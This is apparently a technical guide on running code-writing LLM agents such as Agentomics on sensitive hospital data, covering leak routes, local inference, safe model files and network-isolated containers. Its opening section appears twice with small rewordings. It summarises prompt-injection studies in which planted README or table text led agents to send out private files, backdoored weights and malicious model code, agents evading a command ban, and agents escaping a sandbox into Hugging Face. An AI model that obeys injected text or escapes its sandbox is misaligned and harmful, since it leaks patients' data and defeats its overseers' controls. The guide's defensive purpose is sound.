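# Running code-writing LLM agents on sensitive data: network isolation, local inference and safe model files

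## The task, the data and the two harms

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a text, including computer code. An agent is an LLM that runs in a loop with tools. The model writes a request, such as a command to run, and an ordinary program called the harness passes it to the computer and returns the result. The model then writes its next request. With a shell, which runs typed commands, and a Python interpreter, an agent can do most of what a programmer does at a keyboard, including building machine-learning models, which are programs that derive a rule from past cases and apply it to new ones.

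Hospitals, laboratories and companies hold data that would suit this work but that they are not allowed to show to outsiders. If they give it to an agent, code that no one has read runs on the machine that stores the data. The data can then leak, and the finished model can expose the people who load it to malicious code.

### What the agent does

Agentomics, a system for biomedical data mainly from the University of Malta, does the whole job without human help. The user supplies a CSV file, a plain-text table with one case per line, in which one column holds the label the model should learn to predict. The user can also add a written description of the dataset, which goes straight into the agent's instructions.

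Martinek, Gariboldi and colleagues (2026) list six tools in *Agentomics*. One runs any shell command and can install software packages. Three others write, edit and run files. A fifth looks up documentation for pre-trained biomedical models already on the machine, and the last submits the result of a step. The harness cuts off every tool result at 5,000 characters so that long outputs do not fill the model's context window.

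The agent works through seven steps: it explores the data, splits it into training and validation parts, chooses how to represent it, chooses a type of model, writes and runs a training script, writes an inference script (the program that makes predictions on new data), and looks for patterns in the model's errors. Ordinary code checks the files along the way. For example, it runs the training script on a different subset of the data. If the script fails, the agent receives the error message and has to try again. One pass through the steps takes about half an hour. The LLM then uses the scores to plan the next pass, and when time runs out, Agentomics keeps the pass with the best validation score.

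The output is a folder. It contains the model artefacts, which are the files from training needed to make a prediction, such as the model's weights (its learned numbers) or a fitted preprocessor. It also contains the two scripts, a conda environment (the software packages that the scripts need), a PDF report, and anything else the agent wrote during the run. The instructions from BioGeMT, the research group behind the software, tell users to run the inference script to get a prediction for a new case. The recipient of the model therefore gets a program that an agent wrote as well as the model artefacts.

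Martinek and colleagues ran Agentomics three times on each of 20 public benchmark datasets, and all 60 runs produced a working model. On 11 of the datasets, the best of the three runs beat the best published human result. An eight-hour run cost an average of about $9.40 in model fees. A year earlier, *Agentomics-ML* (Martinek, Gariboldi and colleagues, 2025) reported that a previous version beat the best human result on one of six datasets.

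Taking the best of three runs somewhat overstates the system's performance, since only 19 of the 60 single runs set a new record. More importantly for anyone with secret data, every run used GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model on OpenAI's servers. Agentomics also supports local inference, which means running the language model on hardware the data holder controls, but the 2026 paper has no results for it. A hospital that cannot send its data to OpenAI may therefore not get the same performance.

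### A hospital table

Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will return within 30 days of discharge. Its table has 5,000 rows, one per patient, and 600,000 characters in total. Each 120-character row contains a patient number, age, postcode, diagnosis codes, a few laboratory values, a short free-text note, and whether the patient returned within 30 days. The hospital plans to keep the table private but give the finished model to a second hospital.

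At one byte per character, the table is 0.6 megabytes, small enough to fit in a single e-mail attachment. An alarm for unusually large transfers would probably miss it. Even a partial leak can do damage, because an age, a postcode and a rare diagnosis can be enough to identify someone.

### Two harms

The first harm is that training data leaks. Security engineers use "egress" for any path by which data can leave an isolated environment, and "exfiltration" for an unauthorised transfer along such a path. A program can send the table to a stranger's server during the run. Files that the hospital deliberately releases later can also contain all or part of the table. In either case, the hospital cannot get the data back.

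The second harm falls on whoever loads the model. Serialisation writes an object from a computer's memory to a file, and deserialisation loads it back. Files in pickle, Python's general serialisation format, are small programs that run when loaded, so opening a model can be enough to start malicious code. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) counts around 45,000 repositories, on five model-sharing platforms, that execute arbitrary code when someone loads the model. All of these could do harm, though most may well be harmless in practice. But the count does mean that users have grown used to letting a model run code on their machines.

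A safeguard against one harm may do nothing about the other. Blocking network access protects the first hospital's table while the agent works, but it doesn't protect the second hospital, which opens the model weeks later on a computer that holds its own patients' records and may well be online. Malicious code in the model could then send out those records. Similarly, using a model file that can hold only numbers does not stop an agent from uploading the first hospital's table during the run.

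Strictly, an "air-gapped" machine has no connection to any outside network, but people also use the term for a container with its network switched off on a machine that is itself online. A container is a group of processes with their own restricted view of files, processes and network. It shares the host machine's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can let a process escape. The University of Cambridge's *Docker sandboxes for agentic AI* notes that such escapes have happened, and rates a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel, as a materially stronger boundary.

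### How the harms come about

Data can leak without an attacker. According to BioGeMT's *Understanding Outputs*, the folder that Agentomics leaves behind contains the training and validation tables, in a subfolder next to the one with the best model, as well as files of predictions for the cases in both. A researcher who compresses the whole folder and sends it to the second hospital also sends the 5,000 patients' data. The same page describes an optional link to Weights & Biases, an online service for tracking experiments. If the user has set it up, the service receives traces of the agent's work, which can include rows of data that the agent printed. BioGeMT's *Installation* also describes a mode that runs the agent's code without a container, and warns users to use it only in secure environments. Because these options are convenient and have legitimate uses, I would expect a hospital's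 first leak to come from an honest mistake.

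## The task, the data and the two harms

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a text, including computer code. An agent is an LLM in a loop with tools. The model writes a request, for example to run a command. An ordinary program, the harness, passes the request to the computer and returns the result, and the model then writes its next request. With a shell, which runs typed commands, and a Python interpreter, an agent can do most of what a programmer does at a keyboard, including building machine-learning models, which are programs that derive a rule from past cases and apply it to new ones.

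Hospitals, laboratories and companies hold data that would suit this work but that they are not allowed to share with outsiders. If they give it to an agent, the agent runs code that no person has read on the machine that holds the data. That code can leak the data, and the finished model can contain malicious code that runs when someone loads it.

### What the agent does

Agentomics, a biomedical data system developed mainly at the University of Malta, does the whole job without human help. The user supplies a CSV file, a plain-text table with one case per line, in which one column holds the label the model should learn to predict. The user can also add a written description of the dataset, which goes straight into the agent's instructions.

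*Agentomics* (Martinek, Gariboldi and colleagues, 2026) lists six tools. One runs any shell command and can install software packages. Three others write, edit and run files. A fifth looks up documentation for pre-trained biomedical models already on the machine, and the last submits the result of a step. The harness truncates every tool result to 5,000 characters so that long outputs do not fill the model's context window.

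The agent works through seven steps: it explores the data, splits it into training and validation parts, chooses how to represent it, chooses a model type, writes and runs a training script, writes an inference script (the program that makes predictions on new data), and looks for patterns in the model's predictions. Ordinary code checks the files along the way. For example, it runs the training script on a different subset of the data, and if the script fails, it sends the error message back to the agent, which has to try again. One pass through the steps takes about half an hour. The LLM then plans the next pass from the scores so far, and when time runs out, Agentomics keeps the pass with the best validation score.

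The output is a folder containing the model artefacts, which are the training files needed for prediction, such as the model's weights (its learned numbers) or a fitted preprocessor. The folder also contains the two scripts, a conda environment (the software packages the scripts need), a PDF report, and any other files the agent wrote. The instructions from BioGeMT, the research group behind the software, tell users to run the inference script to get a prediction for a new case. Anyone who receives the model therefore also receives a program that an agent wrote.

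Martinek and colleagues ran Agentomics three times on each of 20 public benchmark datasets, and all 60 runs produced a working model. On 11 datasets, the best of the three runs beat the best published human result. An eight-hour run cost an average of about $9.40 in model fees. Only a year earlier, *Agentomics-ML* (Martinek, Gariboldi and colleagues, 2025) reported that a previous version beat the best human result on one of six datasets.

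Taking the best of three runs somewhat overstates the system's performance, since only 19 of the 60 single runs set a new record. More importantly for anyone with secret data, every run used GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model on OpenAI's servers. Agentomics also supports local inference, running the language model on hardware that the data's holder controls, but the 2026 paper has no results for it. A hospital that cannot send its data to OpenAI may therefore not get the same performance.

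### A hospital table

A hypothetical hospital wants to predict which patients will return within 30 days of discharge. Its table has 5,000 rows, one per patient, of 120 characters each, for a total of 600,000 characters. Each row contains a patient number, age, postcode, diagnosis codes, a few laboratory values, a short free-text note, and whether the patient returned. The hospital plans to keep the table to itself and give the finished model to a second hospital.

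At one byte per character, the table is 0.6 megabytes, smaller than many phone photos. It would fit in a single e-mail attachment and probably wouldn't trigger an alarm for unusually large transfers. Even a partial leak can do damage, because an age, a postcode and a rare diagnosis can be enough to identify someone.

### Two harms

The first harm is that training data leaves the hospital. Security engineers call any path for data out of an isolated environment egress, and an unauthorised transfer along such a path exfiltration. A program can send the table to a stranger's server during the run. All or part of the table can also leave later, inside files that the hospital releases on purpose. In either case, the hospital cannot get the data back.

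The second harm falls on whoever loads the model. Serialisation means writing an object from a computer's memory to a file, and deserialisation means loading it back. Python's general format for this, pickle, produces files that are small programs and run when loaded, so opening a model can be enough to start malicious code. Models that run code on loading are common. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) counts around 45,000 repositories with such models on five model-sharing platforms. The figure includes every repository that could do harm, and most may well be innocent, but it suggests that many users routinely let models run code on their machines.

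A safeguard against one harm may not prevent the other. Closing the network protects the first hospital's table while the agent works, but it does not protect the second hospital, which opens the model weeks later on a computer that holds its own patients' records and may well be online. Malicious code in the model could then send out those records. Conversely, a model file that can hold only numbers does not stop an agent from uploading the first hospital's table during the run.

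Strictly, an "air-gapped" machine has no connection to any outside network, but people also use the term for a container with its network switched off on a machine that is itself online. A container is a group of processes with their own restricted view of files, processes and network. It shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the host machine, so a flaw in the kernel can let a process escape. The University of Cambridge's *Docker sandboxes for agentic AI* notes that such escapes have happened, and rates a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel, as a materially stronger boundary.

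### How the harms come about

Data can leak without an attacker. According to BioGeMT's *Understanding Outputs*, Agentomics' output folder contains the training and validation tables, in a subfolder next to the one with the best model. A researcher who compresses the whole folder and sends it to the second hospital also sends the data of the 5,000 patients. The same page describes an optional link to Weights & Biases, an online service for tracking experiments. If the user sets it up, the service receives traces of the agent's work, which can include rows of data that the agent printed. BioGeMT's *Installation* also describes a mode that runs the agent's code without a container, and warns users to choose it only in secure environments. Because these features are convenient and have legitimate uses, a hospital's first leak will probably come from a mistake.

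When an agent uses a remote model, tool results go to the model provider's servers, and one result of 5,000 characters can hold 41 of the hospital's rows. Some systems send less. *CEDAR* (2026) describes a data-science agent that runs code on the local data and sends the LLM only snapshots and aggregate statistics. The agent also supports models on the user's own premises for cases where even those should stay inside.

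When the agent installs a package, strangers' code runs with the agent's access to the table. A malicious package can send the data out or write something into the model files without having to deceive the language model. It can also arrive as a dependency of a package the agent requested.

Model weights also come from outside. Agentomics ships with pre-trained models for proteins, DNA, RNA and small molecules, and users can add others from Hugging Face, a public host of model files. A tampered file may run code when it is loaded. It may also contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only under a particular condition. Local inference carries the same risk, because the hospital must first download the language model's weights.

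Finally, an agent may pursue its assigned task by unauthorised means. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their cyber skills escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face. According to *17,600 Actions* (2026), an article from Docker, which sells container software, the campaign lasted four and a half days, roughly two and a half of them inside Hugging Face's infrastructure. In a much milder case, a hospital's agent might run short of memory and upload the table to an outside computing service.

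### Text that works as an instruction

The remaining cause is prompt injection, in which the model reads text in a file or page as an instruction even though the user did not give that instruction. A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart.

Kao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *You Told Me to Do It*, measured how often this leads to a leak. They took the README file, which explains how to install the software, from each of 500 GitHub projects and added instructions to send a private file to an outside server that they controlled. The attack succeeded up to 85% of the time, counting only cases where the file arrived at the server.

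The 85% figure comes from a single agent, Claude Computer Use running Claude Sonnet 3.7, which is now an old model. Kao and colleagues tested four model families in a separate experiment with simulated tools, recording whether the model called a function that would have leaked data. It did so in 46% to 79% of trials, depending on the model. These results measure something different from the 85% figure, which does not hold for all four families.

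Checking the text beforehand did not help much. None of 15 human readers spotted the added instructions, although the researchers had asked them to review the files for clarity and had not mentioned security. Automatic detectors either flagged many harmless files or missed many harmful ones. The most useful result for the hospital involves another agent, OpenDevin, which found the private file and issued the command to send it. The file stayed where it was because OpenDevin's container blocked outbound traffic. Kao and colleagues call this a gap in capability, not security, because the model had complied, but the distinction matters little to the data's owner.

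Newer models are still vulnerable to injection. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models a shell inside a container, and on average 19.6% of the attacks succeeded. The rates for the open models that they ran on their own server ranged from 10.4% to 29.9%, so local inference does not prevent injection. Attacks succeeded more often against GPT-5 (26.3%) than against the smaller GPT-5-Nano (8.4%). An explicit warning in the model's instructions cut the rate from 58.2% to 14.3% on a selection of tasks where agents were especially vulnerable. The harness also matters. When the researchers replayed successful attacks in two commercial coding agents, only 22% of them worked again. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) reports success rates of 82% to 91% for models of the GPT-6 generation, but those agents controlled a robot arm, so the figures are weak evidence of the rate for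 a data-science job.

A table can contain such text as easily as a README can. In *Data Agents Under Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six systems that analyse databases, two of them commercial cloud services. Some of their attacks placed instructions and false statements in table cells and free-text notes. Each system was vulnerable to at least five of the eight types of weakness they examined, though some of these types concern wasted computing time, not leaks. In the hospital's table, the obvious place for such text is the note column, especially if it includes words from referral letters or patient questionnaires.

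These rates all apply only when hostile text is present. None of the studies measures how often a hospital's own records contain such text, and tables that staff typed in themselves may almost never contain it. The risk grows when the agent also reads web pages and package documentation. Blocking network access stops the upload in both cases, however the model responds to the text.

### Exits and entrances

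The causes vary but share a few routes, which a hospital can guard without knowing which cause it will face. In its documentation on deploying agents, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, similarly recommends mounting only the folders the task needs, limiting network access, keeping passwords and keys away from the agent, removing system privileges, and layering these controls where the stakes are high. In the table, a "restricted format" is a model file format that can express only numbers, or numbers and a fixed set of operations.

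| Route | What can pass at the hospital | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Exit: model provider | Patient rows in tool results | Local inference |
| Exit: network | The whole table, in one small upload | A container or machine without a network, and a test that the closure holds |
| Exit: released files | Copies of the table, patient details in reports or model files, malicious code for the second hospital | Release of necessary files only, a check for patient data, a restricted format, and a review of the scripts |
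| Entrance: packages | A stranger's code with access to the table | A fixed set of packages that staff check and install before the run |
| Entrance: weights | Code that runs on loading, or a backdoor | Weights from a known source in a restricted format, with a check that the file is unaltered; tests of the finished model, since a format cannot rule out a backdoor |
| Entrance: text in the data | Instructions in the note column | Removal of free text that the model does not need, and a closed network in case an instruction gets through |

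## Choosing where the language model runs

The hospital should decide where the language model will run before it builds anything else. If the model runs on someone else's servers, every request needs a connection out of the hospital, and that connection can carry rows of patient data.

### What a remote model receives

The first request to the model contains the instructions and, in Agentomics, the hospital's description of the dataset. The harness then adds each tool result to the conversation. Martinek and colleagues keep all these messages in the agent's context until the current step passes its checks. A harness normally sends the conversation so far with each new request, so the provider receives a row of data several times if the agent prints it early in a step.

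Printed rows are the most obvious leak, because an agent will print the top of a table to inspect it. Error messages can also leak data and are easier to overlook. If a script tries to convert a postcode column to numbers, Python stops with an error message that includes the postcode it could not convert. Agentomics returns such messages to the model, along with the program lines that led to the error.

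Handling errors is a large share of a coding agent's work. *MedAgentGym* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) presents a training environment for medical coding agents and sorts the agents' actions by type. On questions about a database of intensive-care records, 71% of the actions requested data from the records. On EHRSHOT, a set of 15 prediction tasks that resemble the hospital's readmission job, 40% of the actions dealt with errors. The harness sent error messages to a remote model, GPT-4.1-mini, which rewrote them in plain language, apparently regardless of which model was being tested. A hospital that copied this design with a local model would still send its error messages to an outside server.

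Column statistics are often safer than printed rows, but they can still reveal data about individual patients. The maximum of the age column is one patient's age, and a count of 1 beside a rare diagnosis code describes one person. The CEDAR agent sends its model only snapshots and aggregate statistics, so it reduces this exposure but doesn't eliminate it. In Agentomics, the statistics also end up in more prompts than a printed row does, because the summary of the data exploration step goes into the prompts of all later steps.

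### Why a cap on each result does not protect the table

Agentomics limits each tool result to 5,000 characters, so the agent can read the hospital's whole 600,000-character table in 120 full results, or in 122 if each result holds only whole rows (41 at a time).

An ordinary run can include that many. Across the best run on each of the 20 benchmark datasets, Agentomics completed 364 passes, or about 18 per run. A pass has seven steps, or six when the agent does not split the data again, so a run has roughly 110 to 127 steps. Each step includes at least one tool call and can include many. If each step returned one full result of new rows, the provider would receive at least nine-tenths of the table.

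An agent has no good reason to print that much. It will more likely print the same few rows repeatedly, so a run in which the agent isn't trying to leak data probably exposes a small share of the 5,000 patients. But neither the cap nor the price keeps that share small. Providers bill by the token, a fragment of a word, and at roughly four characters per token the table comes to 150,000 tokens. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max cost $1.25 per million input tokens in January 2026, so sending the whole table once would add about 19 cents, which is easy to miss in a run that costs $9.40 on average.

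An effective limit has to cover the whole run. The hospital could program the harness to stop after it has sent, say, 20,000 characters of tool results. That would still let 166 rows through, and would probably stop the agent long before the agent had a good model.

### The commands that come back

A remote provider also returns the commands that the harness runs on the machine holding the table. The provider, an intruder in its systems or a company in between can therefore control what happens on that machine if it controls the reply. BioGeMT's set-up example for running without Docker uses a key for OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models. With such a service, two companies handle both the rows sent to the model and the commands it returns.

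A container limits the damage from a bad command, but data can still leave it when the model is remote. Even if the hospital closes the container's network and leaves only the harness connected to the provider, a command can print rows of data, which the harness then sends to the provider as a tool result. The hospital cannot block this route without cutting the agent off from its model.

### Four choices

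| Where the model runs | Who can read the rows | Who can change the commands | What the hospital relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public API | The provider, possibly including its staff | The provider | The provider's standard terms |
| API under a no-retention contract | The provider, while it processes the request | The provider | A promise that the hospital can rarely check |
| Attested confidential hardware | Software whose identity the hospital has checked | Whoever wrote that software or trained the model | The maker of the processor, and a review of the software |
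| Local inference | The hospital | The hospital, and whoever trained the model | Its own checks on the model and the server |

The data-use agreements for many datasets rule out using a public API (application programming interface), the connection through which one program sends requests to another. PhysioNet, which distributes medical research data, is a useful example because its rules are public and have become stricter. Two of the databases it distributes, MIMIC-III and eICU, contain intensive-care records without names or other direct identifiers. To get access, researchers must sign an agreement that prohibits sharing the data with third parties, including through an API.

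In April 2023, PhysioNet's *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* suggested Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models, as long as researchers opted out of human review. Xu and colleagues followed this guidance, using no other commercial API and sending Microsoft the opt-out form. Opting out keeps Microsoft's staff from reading the requests, but Microsoft's servers still process the text. Their ethics statement therefore overstates the protection when it says that these steps ensured no third party, including Microsoft, accessed or processed patient information.

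PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services*, which sets out the current rules from September 2025, strongly recommends local models and no longer endorses any platform. Researchers who use a cloud service must verify that it retains nothing, does not train on the data and involves no human review. PhysioNet warns that even a service with "zero data retention" may not meet these requirements because of internal logging or caching, and it tells researchers to avoid any service whose practices they cannot fully verify.

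These rules repeat the ban on sending data through APIs but then set conditions for doing so. Few customers can inspect a provider's logs and caches, so on a strict reading only local inference is clearly allowed. A project that wants to rely on the exception should ask PhysioNet first.

The terms also apply to the finished model. PhysioNet's *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024) tell researchers to treat any model derived from MIMIC as sensitive and to share it only on PhysioNet, under the same agreement as the source data. If the first hospital trained its model on MIMIC, it should share the model with the second hospital through PhysioNet instead of sending it directly.

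The hospital's own table falls under the hospital's contracts and privacy law, not PhysioNet's agreement. But its rows contain postcodes and are probably easier to trace to a person than MIMIC's, so the hospital has little reason to accept looser terms. If it must use a remote model, a no-retention contract is still worth having, because data that the provider deletes at once cannot leak from its archives later. The hospital can also sue if the provider breaks the contract, though it may never find out about the breach.

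### Confidential hardware

Confidential hardware lets the customer verify part of what the provider would otherwise only promise. The processor protects a virtual machine's memory from the host's operating system and from the hypervisor, the program that manages virtual machines, so the computer's operator cannot simply read it. In a procedure called attestation, the hardware computes and signs a fingerprint of the virtual machine's software at startup, and the customer sends its data only if the fingerprint matches the one it expects.

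*AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) uses Arm's version of this technology to protect a whole agent. It runs the agent program, the language model and outside applications in separate virtual machines, each with its own attestation. Users no longer have to trust the hypervisor, which has about 300,000 lines of code, but they do have to trust a monitor program of about 27,000 lines. The protection also covers the model's key-value cache, which stores a processed form of the text so far and, in the hospital's case, would contain information from patient rows. The system ran less than 5.15% slower than an ordinary one.

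That figure comes from a prototype on a small single-board computer, because nobody was selling hardware with the Arm feature yet. It is little evidence of the overhead of protecting a large model on a provider's graphics processors. AgenTEE also protects the vendors' prompts and model weights on a user's device, whereas the hospital wants to protect its rows on a vendor's machine. The same mechanism can serve both purposes, but the threats differ. Abdollahi and colleagues exclude physical attacks and side channels, which are leaks through traces such as timing. The hospital cannot dismiss physical attacks as easily, because a cloud provider has physical access to the machine.

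A matching fingerprint identifies the software but does not show that it is safe. Software that writes every request to an outside log can still pass attestation. Someone the hospital trusts therefore has to review the code, and the graphics processors that run the model need the same protection as the main processor. Under those conditions, confidential hardware is much better than a contract alone. It can also tie the service to particular model weights, so that the provider cannot secretly swap the model that writes the commands. However, PhysioNet's rules make no exception for confidential hardware.

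### Weights, code and templates

With local inference, the rows stay on the hospital's machines, and no outside company can change the commands during a run. But the hospital has to download the model first, and it becomes responsible for checking the download.

Pinning and hashing protect against tampering. Pinning a model means specifying one exact version instead of "the latest". A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing a single character of the file changes the hash. A staff member downloads the pinned version on a connected machine, computes the hash of each file and compares it with the publisher's listed value. The machine that runs the model recomputes the hashes before each run and stops if any of them differs.

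A matching hash proves that the hospital has the file the publisher released, but the publisher could still be dishonest. The hash also can't verify the compressed copies that other people make to fit large models on smaller graphics processors, because compression changes the hash. A hospital that needs a smaller version would do better to compress the original weights itself.

Some models come with Python code that the loading program has to run because it has no built-in support for the model's design. Programmers call this remote code because it comes from the publisher's repository, but it runs on the user's machine with the user's access to files. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly half of the 60 top text-generation models on Hugging Face need such code, and that malicious remote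 code can compromise private data even when training happens offline. Hugging Face's Transformers library runs remote code only if the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` option. The hospital should leave that option off and choose a model whose design the serving program already supports. This rules out some new models until serving programs support them.

The chat template is a script, usually supplied with the weights, that arranges the instructions, messages and tool results into the single text that the model reads. Someone who alters the template can add an instruction to every conversation without changing the weights, and the user would not see the added instruction on the screen. Templates are short enough to read in full, so the hospital should also read the one it uses and include it among the files that it hashes.

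A model file that is safe to load can still contain a model trained to misuse its tools, so the agent needs a closed network even when the model runs locally.

### The server and the harness

A serving program loads the weights and answers the harness's requests. Agentomics supports Ollama, a popular open-source serving program. In May 2026, the security company Cyera warned of a serious flaw in Ollama versions before 0.17.1 that could let a remote attacker read the server's memory without logging in. The flaw probably affected more than 300,000 servers, according to The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026). ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026) lists prompts, messages and access keys among the data at risk. On the hospital's server, the prompts would include patient rows. The flaw was in Ollama's code for reading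 model files, so even a file that contains only numbers can be unsafe if the program that opens it has a flaw.

An update fixes this vulnerability, but limiting who can reach the server also helps protect against the next one. In its Agentomics instructions, BioGeMT tells users who run the agent in Docker to make Ollama listen on the host, and gives 0.0.0.0:11434 as an example. The address 0.0.0.0 makes Ollama listen on all of the machine's network interfaces. Unless a firewall blocks them, other computers on the hospital's network can then use the server, and so can anyone on the internet if the machine has a public address. BioGeMT rates the security of its Ollama mode as high, which is too generous when other computers on the network can reach the server. The server should accept connections only from the agent's container, by one of the methods in the next section.

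Once the model weights are on the server, it needs no outbound connections, and the hospital should block them so that a tampered server cannot send prompts elsewhere. If the harness uses a remote model for a side task, as Xu and colleagues' harness did for error messages, the block will also reveal this by making the call fail.

Logs can still expose the data despite these protections. A server with detailed logging writes prompts to disk, and backup or monitoring software may then copy them to other machines. The simplest remedy is to turn off prompt logging. If the hospital needs a record of the agent's work, it should protect the logs as strictly as the table.

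The harness needs at least as much suspicion as the server, since it passes the model's commands to the computer. Zhang, Li and colleagues audited the source code of this layer in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (June 2026). They collected 446 publicly disclosed flaws in OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own computers, and sorted them by what the faulty code was supposed to do: prepare prompts, execute tools, isolate tasks, communicate over the network or check who may give orders. The network flaws matter most for leaks. They include writing passwords into logs and fetching any web address the model supplies.

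These are ordinary programming errors, but they do more damage in such an agent than in most programs because every part of it runs with the full privileges of the person who started it. A mistake in one part can affect anything that person can access.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how well automatic scanners find the flaws. They wrote special search rules based on 229 older flaws and tried them on 217 newer ones. The scanner Semgrep found 21.7% of the newer flaws with its standard rules and 66.8% with the special rules. Another scanner, CodeQL, found 13.8% with its standard rules and 75.1% with the special rules, which still left 54 flaws undetected. All the flaws came from a single project and had already been reported, so the scanners might do worse on unknown flaws or on other agents. When the researchers tried the special rules on current code, people had to sort through many of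 the warnings by hand.

A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that a harness is safe. It makes more sense to assume that the harness has flaws and to run it under a separate user account with no stored passwords and access only to the files for this job.

### What local inference costs in capability

The main argument against local inference is that the best models may not be available for it. In 2025, Xu and colleagues found a large gap between GPT-4.1 and the open models they tested. GPT-4.1 averaged 70.15 on their eight sets of medical coding tasks, while QwQ-32B, the best open model without extra training, averaged 51.50. On the EHRSHOT prediction tasks, the scores were 87.93 and 55.05. All of these models are now old, and none of the open ones had more than about 70 billion parameters (learned numbers), so we can infer little about today's models from the size of the gap.

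Another of their results will probably stay relevant for longer. They trained an open model with 14 billion parameters on records of successful runs, and its average score rose from 20.12 to 66.37, close to GPT-4.1's. On four other sets of medical tasks, however, the model scored 27.91 with the training and 27.92 without it. A hospital considering a specialised local model should therefore test it on a task that its makers did not train it for.

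Newer open models do well at choosing and calling tools. In *System 1 agents*, Tzanis and Klontzas (2026) tested nine of them on local hardware, each with and without a reasoning mode in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The models received requests in plain language and had to pick the right one of 157 imaging and biomedical tools and fill in the right values, or decline if no tool fitted. Qwen3.5-27B without reasoning did best, handling 91.3% of 1,952 requests entirely correctly. Reasoning improved the results of five models and worsened those of four. Every model fitted on one graphics processor with 48 gigabytes of memory, which a hospital can afford.

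Depending on the setting, between 5.5% and 19.7% of the models' calls contained at least one value with no basis in the request or the tool's description. Tzanis and Klontzas also wrote 174 requests that left out a necessary value. The most accurate setting invented the missing value for 27.6% of these requests, and the worst did so for 62.1%.

Many of the invented values were hyperparameters, the adjustable settings of a training procedure. The agent in Agentomics is supposed to choose those, so inventing them is not an error for an agent that builds models. If the agent invents a file path, the script usually fails, and the agent can correct it. A wrong assumption is worse when the script still runs. For example, an agent might treat a missing laboratory value as zero, and Agentomics' checks on whether the scripts run would not detect it.

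Tzanis and Klontzas propose their own system as the solution. It picks tools and values from a menu instead of writing text, and its best version chose the right tool, or correctly declined, for 97.0% of requests, without inventing anything. It cannot write a training script, so it does not replace a coding agent. Their study also does not measure what a hospital loses by running models locally, because it included no cloud models or coding tasks.

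No such measurement exists for Agentomics, and Martinek and colleagues list their reliance on a single remote model as a limitation of their study. The hospital can make the measurement by running Agentomics on a public dataset about the size of its own table, three times with the remote model and three times with a local one. This puts no patient at risk, and the three remote runs would cost about $28 in model fees. One run of each would not be enough because the results vary widely. On one protein dataset, three runs with the same remote model had scores ranging from 0.247 to 0.934, where 1 is perfect.

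The test also shows whether the hospital's hardware is adequate. The local models in Tzanis and Klontzas's comparison used roughly 12 to 45 gigabytes of graphics memory. Martinek and colleagues trained their models on an Nvidia RTX A4000, which has 16 gigabytes. Most of the local language models would not fit on that card, and the smallest would leave little room for training, so the hospital should plan for a second graphics processor.

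If the local model performs nearly as well as the remote one, the hospital should use it. If it does much worse, the remote model can write the scripts using an invented table with the same columns as the real one. Staff then read the scripts, run them on the real table, and send nothing back to the provider. This keeps every patient's row inside the hospital, but the agent can't adjust its scripts to the real data, so the result may well be worse than that of a full remote run.

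## Building a container without a network

Local inference keeps the hospital's rows away from a model provider, but the programs the agent writes can still open network connections. Switching off the container's network blocks all of these connections and takes a single option. Most of the work is making the container useful afterwards, because the agent can no longer download packages or call its model in the usual way.

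### How a container isolates

The host's kernel uses namespaces to limit what a container's processes can see of the machine. Docker, a widely used container engine, uses six kinds of namespace, according to Infosec Institute. They cover processes, users, host names, communication between processes, mounted folders and network interfaces.

The network namespace matters most here. A new one contains only a loopback interface, which programs inside the container can use to communicate with each other. Docker normally adds a virtual cable to the host, which forwards the container's traffic to the outside. The option `--network none` omits the cable. If a program then tries to upload the table, the kernel returns an error, whatever method the program uses.

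A list of forbidden commands is much easier to get around than a container without a network. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer, 2026) mentions reports of agents that evaded a ban on the `git` command by calling git's functions from a Python script.

The kernel can also restrict a container in other ways. Control groups cap a container's memory, processor time and number of processes. A system-call filter limits which requests programs can make to the kernel, and Docker's default filter blocks a few dozen of the more than 300 system calls. Linux also divides the powers of root, the administrator account, into about 40 capabilities, and the engine can remove all of them from a container. The engine can also mount a folder read-only, so that programs can read its files but not change them.

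Some of these restrictions are off by default. Docker tells users to check a container's configuration, including the defaults, for loopholes. One default to change is the user account. Processes in a Docker container run as root unless the image or the user specifies another account, and in a standard installation this is the same root account as on the host. A process that escapes the container therefore has the identity of the host's administrator.

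### What an attacker has to break

| Isolation | What an attacker must break to reach the host | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Plain container | The host's kernel, the program that starts containers, or a careless configuration | Very little |
| User-space kernel (gVisor) | gVisor's own kernel, then the host's kernel through the few requests that gVisor may make | Slower file access, and some programs do not run |
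| MicroVM | The virtual machine monitor, usually after taking over the guest's kernel | More memory, and harder access to graphics processors |
| Separate computer with no connection | No software route exists; someone has to carry the data out | A second machine, and manual transfers |

In a plain container, the agent's programs call the host's kernel directly, so one serious kernel flaw can be enough to let them escape. The software that runs the container can also have flaws. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) cites a since-patched flaw in runc, the program that starts containers for Docker, that let a crafted container reach the host's files.

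gVisor puts a second kernel, the Sentry, between the container and the host. The Sentry runs as an ordinary program and answers the container's system calls itself. As gVisor explains, it does not pass them through to the host, though it makes some requests of its own. The design aims to ensure that no single vulnerability compromises the host, in the words of gVisor (2019).

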